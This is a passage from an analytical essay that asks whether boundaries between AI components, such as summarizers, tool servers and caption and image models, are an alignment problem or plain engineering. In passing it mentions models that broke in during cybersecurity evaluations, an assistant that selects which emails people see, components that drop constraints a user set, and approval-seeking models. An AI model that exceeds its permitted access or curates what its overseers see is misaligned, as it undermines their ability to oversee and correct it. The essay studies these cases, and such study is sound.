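The two faults also interact, much as Kulveit and colleagues would predict. Showing this assistant the other thirty emails might only give it more material to select from, and a more capable model would select more skilfully. It is therefore safer to start by improving what people can see and stop, and then improve what the assistant receives. The order would hardly matter if the assistant were well-intentioned.

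Real incidents are not labeled this way. Going by Anthropic's first account, the break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations would belong in the second row, but Anthropic later blamed the models as well. It could revise its view only because it had kept complete records and could restart the models from the same point with different information.

### Ordinary engineering or something more?

The main argument for treating these boundaries as ordinary engineering is that standard repairs have worked, such as rebuilding a cache, reinserting a rule after compaction and sending a shared specification. None of these changes a model. In the audit experiment, ordinary code detected over 90% of the planted faults. Many remaining faults seem to exist because nobody has done the routine work. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of instruction files in which 84 to 96% of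 the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

Most of these components have no goals, so their boundaries fall outside alignment even under Kulveit's definition. Calling the work alignment could also do harm if it led researchers to believe they were making progress on the goals of powerful AI when they were improving search tools. Yudkowsky's complaint about the diagram would then apply.

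One argument against is that engineers cannot always specify in advance what information must cross a boundary. They can require a search tool to return a total, because everyone can agree on what a total is, but they cannot list everything in a conversation that a user would want an agent to remember. A component that shortens the conversation can easily quote "Leave out the budget figures", but whether that instruction also covers a sentence about the project being over budget depends on why the user said it. The component has to make that judgement, and a program cannot fully check the result. The audit experiment showed the same limit with paraphrased constraints.

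The components that make these judgements are trained models with systematic tendencies, such as keeping the information they need to continue a task and dropping information about what they should leave alone. Nobody chose this tendency, and conventional software has no close equivalent. It may be too weak to count as a goal, but it is a mismatch between what training produced and what the user wants, which many researchers would call an alignment failure.

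Testing the parts separately is also less reliable than in most software. In the cat example, the captions and the pictures would each have passed a test. Ordinary programs have integration faults too, and engineers test for them by running the whole system. But those engineers can usually use a specification to identify which part is at fault, whereas neither part was at fault in the cat example.

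These arguments apply to different boundaries. A result count, a recipient's address or a stale cache can be specified and checked, so the engineering view is convincing in those cases. It is less convincing where a model selects what information another model or a person receives. It is least convincing where the two sides have conflicting goals, as with a tool server whose operator competes for business or a model that has learned to seek approval.

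For boundaries between two well-intentioned models, the main open question is how much joint training adds beyond good engineering. The SysDPO experiments compared joint training with plain prompts, separate training and picking the best of four attempts. They did not test a carefully designed boundary, such as captions with a numerical anger level that the image model had learned to follow. If such an interface matched the 73% from joint training, there would be little reason to treat the boundary between caption writer and image generator as more than a design problem.
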